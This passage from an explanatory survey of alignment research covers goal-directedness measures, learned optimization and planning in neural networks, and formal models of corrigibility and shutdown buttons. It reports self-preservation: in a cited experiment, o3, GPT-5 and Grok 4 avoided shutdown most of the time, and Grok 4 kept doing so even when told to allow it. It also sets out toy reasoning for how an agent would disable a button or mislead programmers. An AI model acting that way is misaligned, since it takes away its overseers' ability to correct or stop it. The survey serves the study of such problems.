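The mouse with a cold scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and a mouse that avoids cheese gets a negative score. The formula gives no score for the stone or the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could also handle them. In both cases the best possible performance is no better than random, so the formula divides zero by zero.

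Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested each part separately to find out what language models were able to do. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. They first asked the model just to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully during the whole task. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, careful measuring would give 16.2 cm, and the model's towers average 15.9 cm, then the model gains 0.9 cm over random out of a possible 1.2 cm, and its score is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75.

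In spring 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks of this kind. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

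This is good evidence that models don't always use the abilities they have, but it doesn't by itself show that they are unwilling to. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model that skips measurements could be pursuing that goal well. Everitt and colleagues say they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Their method also works only for tasks that split neatly into parts, and it assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one.

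Whether a model keeps pursuing its goal over time is a separate question. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. The best system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but every model drifted to some extent.

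### Looking inside the network

The Go player's behavior was misleading because it didn't reveal his beliefs, which is one reason to look inside a system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They call a policy goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few events. A policy that earns such rewards usually has to plan ahead.

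To avoid checking every reward function, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish policies optimized for random rewards from policies generated by picking actions at random. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having been optimized, the policy's score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. In small artificial environments, the most useful feature was whether a policy ever stayed put, since optimized policies did so less often. But the classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish policies optimized for sparse rewards from those optimized for dense ones.

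Xu and Rivera took trained policies for a simulated taxi and randomly replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi in place with actions that moved it. Their classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, which surprised them. This suggests that the score was a proxy for goal-directedness, and the classifier may simply have learned to recognize movement.

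They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in a text, and others from one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the activations could rank new copies by how sparse their training had been, even when they had learned from different problems. However, this probably has little to do with goals. Sparse rewards in a maze force a system to plan, but a model that learns from one token per text is still only predicting text, with less feedback.

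Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognizable trace inside a network. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie in the world, as when a mouse seeks cheese but represents it only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights, the numbers set by training, but did no better than chance. This is evidence against a single signature shared by separately trained networks, but it doesn't rule out finding goal information in a particular network's activations.

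In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square through grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change how well the model did. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

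Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to read a map of the grid from the model's activations. The map identified about 70% of the squares correctly but showed the goal's position only roughly. They used the map to judge the model's moves by what the model seemed to believe about the grid, as the Go player's case requires. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures might be sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of the grid.

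That figure needs some caution because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal on an open grid, so some wrong moves would look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, about 87% against 82.5% for the decoded map. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as right.

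A readable map does not prove that the model uses it, either. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of one. Arghal and colleagues tried this kind of intervention by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. Changing one layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the model's answer.

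## Whether a trained neural network contains an optimizer

Filan wanted a definition of an optimizer that people could check against a program before running it. The year after his bottle-cap post, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues proposed one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition includes a route planner that compares ways across town and picks the quickest, but excludes a bottle cap.

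Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in trained neural networks. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights for those that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if this search produced a network that runs a search of its own, which they called a mesa-optimizer. Such a network might search for something other than what the training rewarded. For example, a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or for red things. They also compared training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. But humans pursue other goals, and some decide not to have children.

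### Why look inside

On AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research, Filan asked Hubinger why we should define optimizers by their internals when training mostly selects for behavior. Hubinger replied that a network that searches and one that relies on many rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training, then differently in new situations. Which one we get depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to find some kinds of network more easily than others. To estimate how likely these biases are to produce an optimizer, we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside. Hubinger expects training to favor search, because search is fairly simple and works in many situations.

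This is a good reason to look inside a network, but it doesn't show that search is what to look for. *Risks from Learned Optimization* assumes that search is enough to make a system pursue an objective coherently, but says in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Humans, keys and chests

Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, offered two false negatives, the first of which was humans. Barnett thinks that a person making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives and finds them mostly by rules of thumb. He also doubts that anyone could extract a coherent objective from a brain. If he is right, the definition excludes humans, who were supposed to illustrate it.

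Commenters replied that people do sometimes search explicitly, for instance when they try to get out of debt. One imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day, while Carol would leave only if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning his escape. He resembles Carol psychologically, but the prison has to guard against him as it does against Alice. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time have a 99.999% chance of holding Carol, whereas Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once. The example is a good argument for worrying about search, but it changes the question from whether Bob is an optimizer to which parts of his behavior come from search.

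Barnett's second example was a toy environment he invented, a maze containing keys and chests. An agent picks up any key it touches, and if it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns a reward. During training there are more chests than keys, so an agent that chases keys will keep running into chests and do well. At test time there are more keys than chests, so the same agent wastes most of the effort it spends on keys.

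Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with neural networks that received the maze as an image. They trained the networks with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

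*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reuses the environment, notes that in many layouts an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests. The choice of test therefore matters, and most mazes with ten keys and three chests do distinguish the two agents.

Barnett argued that a network needs no real search to behave like this. It could follow a wall until it sees a key, then move toward the key. The definition would then exclude a system that competently pursues the wrong thing. *Selection vs Control* similarly objects that the definition covers only selection, which compares options, and not control, which steers as it goes. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without comparing possible futures.

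Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. They defined the failure by behavior, using Orseau's comparison of agents and devices. In a separate grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent under this comparison, while a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had less than 7%. But they didn't check whether the key-collecting networks were searching. These networks were feedforward, meaning that information passes through them once from input to output. Barnett took that as a reason to doubt that they search, but later work on chess makes it a weak reason.

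A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* replied to Barnett that he was happy to drop the claim that dangerous systems are optimizers in the paper's sense, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that training used to select it. This concession is reasonable, but if dangerous networks needn't store an explicit objective, a tool that looks for such objectives could fail to detect them.

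### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a very strong chess engine that tries out sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to, so the engine as a whole clearly fits the 2019 definition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes this search and studies only the network that suggests moves. This network takes one position as input and outputs its suggestions in a single pass, yet it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

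They wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, white moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and white moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

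To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an effect closer to a cut from 50% to 37%. They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, cut the probability from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from activations. It identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it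 on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but look-ahead alone doesn't meet the definition. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the same network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. That comes closer to the definition, though comparing lines also requires some way of scoring them.

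Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more awkward case in the same network. They determined which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. About 46% of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that the network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, although the effects were somewhat smaller.

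The right line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was better for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. So the network contains look-ahead and a score that would have picked the better move, but neither reliably determines its move. Whether this network is an optimizer is a bad question for the same reason it was for Bob.

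### Planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning helps because a box pushed into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. The paper counts the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

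For each square, Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first planned a direct route, then switched to a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. The plans improved when the player was made to stand still for five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation.

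They then tried to change the plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long path, they altered the activations to mean "never step here" along the short path and added one arrow pointing down the long path. The player took the long path and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they altered. A similar change made the player push a box along a longer route 56% to 81% of the time. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

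Of all these studies, this one comes closest to confirming the 2019 definition. The network forms routes, revises them and follows the result. But the evidence that it evaluates routes consists mostly of examples in which it seems to. Bush and colleagues' definition also requires search but not an explicitly represented objective, which is what people worried about misaligned goals most want to find.

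### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that they do this by gradient descent, the same method people use to train networks.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), then asks for y when x is 3. A learner assumes that y = wx, starts with w = 0 and adjusts w to reduce half the sum of squared errors. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

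w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

and a prediction of 3. We can get the same prediction without mentioning w, by multiplying each example's y by the product of its x and the new x, then adding up:

0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 3

This is a weighted sum of the example answers. A simplified transformer layer computes such a sum, so one layer can carry out one step. A second step would raise the prediction to 4.5, and further steps would approach the correct answer, 6.

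Whether the layer fits the definition depends on how we describe it. If we describe it as gradient descent, it improves w according to an objective, the squared error. But we can also describe it as a weighted sum, which contains no search, and no part of it computes the error. Jenner and colleagues add that the research they cite on learned optimization, including von Oswald's, uses networks trained for the purpose on simple problems.

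Even if we call this optimization, it need not be dangerous. *Risks from Learned Optimization* was particularly concerned about objectives that extend to the real world. Gaining money or ensuring its own survival would not help a network fit a line to a few numbers, any more than it would help Flint's program compute a square root. So even when the definition correctly identifies an optimizer, we may still know little about whether it is dangerous.

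### Planning in language models

Language models produce text one token at a time, but in good text, earlier words often have to fit a later one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant".

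The experiment used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was correct. Disabling the internal features that represented words like "accountant" made "an" less likely. Strengthening those features fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in some of the smaller models.

Rhyming couplets require longer plans. An earlier study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", selected "rabbit" in advance and wrote the next line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in their larger models about 40% of the time by altering features at the end of the first line. But the words the models then wrote didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so the models represented a rhyme in advance without planning the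 line around it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) uses almost the same two-part definition and reports planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) got a more mixed result by testing separately whether a probe can read information in a model and whether the model uses it. In the larger models, probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the rate varied widely among the five pairs of couplets they tried. The replacement had almost no effect in every other model they tested, because those models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.

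The models in these studies fit the definition of an optimizer only loosely. A model that prepares for "rabbit" has something like a goal, but the experiments don't show it comparing "rabbit" with other words using an explicit score.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for scores directly. They had three language models move through 5-by-5 grids in which the models could see only the neighbouring squares, and trained probes to read how good each move was. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in only 12.6% of grids and often walked back and forth. In 58.3% of the positions examined, it chose a wrong move although the probe identified the best one. It chose the best move when the probe missed it in fewer than 2%. In a simulated online shop, the probe identified the better of two products but the model preferred the worse one in 40% to 44% of all cases examined, depending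 on the model.

Luo and colleagues decided what counted as a good move and trained the probes to find it, so the probes' success doesn't prove that the model uses this information as a score. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had only limited and inconsistent effects. A different change, learned from how activations naturally differ between better and worse actions, worked better. Using the probe to decide when to apply this change, they raised Qwen2.5-32B's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452. As in the chess network, information about which action is better can be present without determining what the system does.

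Transformers can still learn to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that explores a network of connected points and can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps with 5 layers and 129 with 10. The paper also proves that ordinary training can find this solution, given suitable examples with the reasoning written out.

The 2019 definition doesn't settle whether written reasoning counts as internal search. A language model that writes down three plans, compares them and picks one is certainly searching, but whether the search is internal depends on whether the model's notes count as part of the system. The same question applies to Leela, because the engine searches explicitly whether or not the network inside it does. The location of the search matters for safety even if the definition leaves it out, because people can read a model's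 notes much more easily than its activations.

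## Corrigibility: small models of a machine with an off switch

If people can't reliably tell from a network's activations what it is trying to do, they will want to be able to stop and fix it. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its operators do this. Corrigibility is harder to achieve than it sounds, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say in *Corrigibility* that a corrigible system should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and stay correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems.

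Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no incentive to resist. They objected to the obvious alternative, penalizing deception and resistance, because the system would then look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of "deception" didn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### A button between two actions

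To study this, they shrank the problem to a shutdown button. An agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. The programmers have written one utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
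2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the normal goal.

The simplest combination uses the first function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4. Preventing a press then gains the agent 6, so it will disable the button or mislead the programmers if doing so loses it less utility than it expects to gain. If shutdown is instead worth 15, the agent gains 5 from a press and might do something harmful to provoke one.

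Setting both values to 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of normal operation to 50, it will again have an incentive to protect itself from the button.

### Paying the agent for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a correction called utility indifference. Whenever someone presses the button, the agent gets a bonus that makes up the difference between the two cases. For a first action a, the bonus is

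f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

In the example, the bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. Shutdown is now worth 4 + 6 = 10, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the bonus depends only on its first action and can't affect its choice of the second.

But the agent is now indifferent to whether shutdown works. For example, it might be writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can include a stop control, at a penalty of 0.1 for the time and effort, or leave it out, in which case the machines will keep running after a shutdown and do terrible damage.

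| Software | Normal operation | Shutdown | Bonus | Shutdown with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop control | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves out the control because the bonus compensates it in full for the damage. It does this however small the saving and however bad the damage, which violates the fourth requirement.

The bonus also breaks the second and third requirements, though less obviously. An agent with this correction values each action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so normal operation is worth 10, and the bonus raises the value of a press to 10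 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although it can't change how the coin lands. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it, which would raise the value from 0 to 5.

An agent that couldn't reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to a destructive act after any disappointment, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this fault. The failure with the machinery looked harder to fix, because the method works by full compensation. They also noticed that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict, since nobody had said how much of its normal goal an agent should sacrifice to keep its shutdown working.

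The model assumes that the programmers can define "shut down", which is difficult on a real building site. Stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, and taking down a half-finished building safely might require parts of the system to keep running for days. The model also assigns a probability to the button being pressed but doesn't include the programmers' reasons for pressing it.

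### A robot that doesn't know what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) centers its model on why the human would press the off switch. The robot's goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and being off is worth 0. The human knows which case it is, but the robot doesn't.

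- Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Deferring to a human who never errs yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human stops the bad action.
- If the human errs with probability p in either case, deferring yields 0.8 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.2 × p × 20 = 8 − 12p.

Deferring therefore beats acting at once only if p is below 1/3. Unlike the agent in the 2015 model, this robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a press gives it information about its own goal.

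That reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1p, so the robot does better by acting at once if the human errs more than about 2% of the time. If it is certain, acting at once is better whenever the human might err. Sometimes we want a robot that doesn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

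They assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, rather than using a fixed p. With one setting of their formula, a person would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12%, and deferring would yield about 5.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops their assumptions and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

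A designer can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. The game also has only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the example, this would yield 8 if the other source were reliable, more than the robot gets by deferring to any human who makes mistakes.

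### A plus sign in the wrong place

The machine must also interpret what it learns correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game. Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and advises the machine. In one machine out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign in the formula for the human's reward, so the machine assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54.

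The faulty machine correctly assumes that people nearly always give the best advice. But both values it considers possible for the risky action are above 1, so no advice can change what it does. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the human can't gain more than 2 in any game, they are better off not playing, whatever advice they give.

Carey then added a shutdown button and tried to repair the design:

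| Design | What the faulty machine does when told to shut down | Can the human come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | No |
| Fixed code forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but there is a way around the button | Avoids the button | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do the sound machines | No, the result is 0 |
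| The same, with compensation for shutting down and a small cost for avoiding the button | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, with compensation and a small gain for avoiding the button | Avoids the button | No |

The last two designs use a simple version of utility indifference, and whether it works depends on a trivial detail, namely whether the machine gains or loses slightly by dismantling the button. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, because a machine might find another use for the button's hardware.

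These results depend on the machine assigning no probability to an error in its formula. A designer who anticipated sign errors could program the machine to allow for them, which would give it a reason to obey people. But Carey argues that a wrong starting belief or discount rate could cause similar problems, and that no practical system can be uncertain about everything that might matter. People need an off switch most when their other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those precautions. Carey would rather rely on one small piece of checked code than on an entire theory of human values, though the third design shows that a smart enough machine may bypass that code.

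### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would avoid the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements by dropping the separate normal goal. In *0. CAST*, the introduction to his 2024 sequence of posts, he argues that developers should train a system only to be corrigible, and that training it to have corrigibility as one of many good properties is probably a bad idea. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), the system's overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. It would still do useful work, but only because those people asked for it. On the building site, it would have no separate goal that the stop control could interfere with.

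Harms thinks corrigibility is a simpler and more forgiving target than human values. If developers narrowly miss it, the system may still accept enough correction for them to fix the rest. Critics reply that a small change to a mind could greatly change how corrigible it is. For example, a system might accept every correction except changes to its list of who is in charge. It would pass almost any test, but its operators couldn't take control away from a thief whose name was already on the list. Even a perfectly corrigible system might be easier to misuse than one with good values, because it would help whoever controlled it.

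Harms explained corrigibility mainly through a long list of situations and how a corrigible system would behave in each. In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility* (2024), he wrote that finding a simple, natural concept matters more than finding a precise measure, because capturing exactly the right thing in mathematics is hard. He proposed a measure anyway, and reported that it solved the shutdown-button problem better than anything else he had seen. But he warned that it almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility.

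The warning was justified. Later criticism showed that if people's actions matched their values, as they normally would, a system that maximized the measure would try to ruin the universe as widely as it could. Harms accepted that the formalism had failed, but he still considers corrigibility a promising target. This is reasonable, because the failure refutes only the formula, not the list of situations. Without the formula, the proposal currently depends on the list and on the hope that a trained system would generalize from those examples the way Harms does. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested this, and Harms was looking for collaborators.

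### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley keeps the agent's normal goal but changes the kind of preferences it has. *The Shutdown Problem*, an early statement of his proposal, specifies an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The specification leaves out the 2015 requirement about building other systems.

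An agent with a utility function has complete preferences: for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Any improvement to one outcome breaks exact indifference, so an agent that is indifferent between a short run with two coins and a long run with three must prefer a long run with four. Thornley wants an agent that has no preference between the short run and any of the long ones, even though it prefers four coins to three when both runs are long. People often have preferences like this. Someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose after one of them offers an extra $100 a year.

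Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Thornley says an agent has a preference between options if it reliably picks one, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in this way. In their main example, the agent collects coins in a small grid for four steps, or for eight if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and in a long run 3. The agent plays the same grid 64 times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward for a coin of value c in round i is

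0.9^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here n is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. In the second round, choosing the same length again multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05, so the agent does best by varying the length. It can't remember its last choice, so it has to choose at random. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button. The specially trained ones pressed it about half the time, then took the best coin available for that length.

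Thornley and colleagues address the worry that a machine that delays its own shutdown half the time is unsafe. They answer that in the real world an agent rarely chooses exactly how long it will run. It can only change the odds, usually by giving something up. They argue that an agent with no preference between two running times won't give anything up to make one of them likelier, just as someone happy to decide by tossing a coin won't pay to have the coin biased.

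Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with the same kind of reward and tested them on grids they had never seen. A later account of this work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tests the argument about costs on two small language models. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor:

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
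|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes its expected score will change the odds, while one with the preferences Thornley wants will leave them alone, because changing them lowers the score by a point no matter when shutdown comes. After the special training, the average probability of changing the odds on such prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is encouraging, because the training prompts contained no such gambles. But the models were choosing from listed options, and a probability of 0.23 is far too high for a safety measure. Llama also learned something cruder than intended, since it became reluctant to change the odds even when doing so improved the score no matter when shutdown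 came.

In that last case, an agent with the intended preferences *should* change the odds. It leaves its shutdown alone only if interfering has a downside, and Thornley and colleagues explicitly assume that resistance always has one. Carey's last design shows why this assumption matters. If a machine can do its job slightly better by reusing the button's hardware, however long it expects to run, these preferences give it no reason to leave the button alone.

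Another objection, from John Wentworth and David Lorell, is that agents with incomplete preferences can swap their way to a worse option than the one they started with. An agent might swap a long run with three coins for a short run with two, then swap that for a long run with one coin, because it has no preference between the options in either swap. Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with theorems meant to show that such agents need not make this mistake. For example, an agent could refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

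Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the special training makes the agent less useful. In the first grid, the specially trained agent averages about 2.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 3. If the coin in the long run were worth 300, the specially trained agent would still ignore it half the time and average 151. The experimenters' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the measure because an agent that always went for the larger total would have to prefer longer runs. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in realistic settings, where the agent would act roughly like a person who believes they can't affect when they will die, but nobody has tested this yet.

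Thorstad also thinks the case for such a drastic remedy is weak. Thornley had proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed. Thorstad replies that this ignores what the agent would prefer once someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. As evidence, Thorstad cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which language models learned, partway through a set of mathematics problems, that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

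The dog obeys because it already cares what its owner wants. Thornley and colleagues intend their method as a second line of defence for agents that turn out not to care, and Grok 4's result suggests that a clear request isn't always enough. Thorstad replies that someone still has to show that advanced systems are likely to care so little that they would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning. None of the toy models can show whether this is likely, because each takes the agent's preferences as given.

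## Abstraction: natural latents and a theorem that failed

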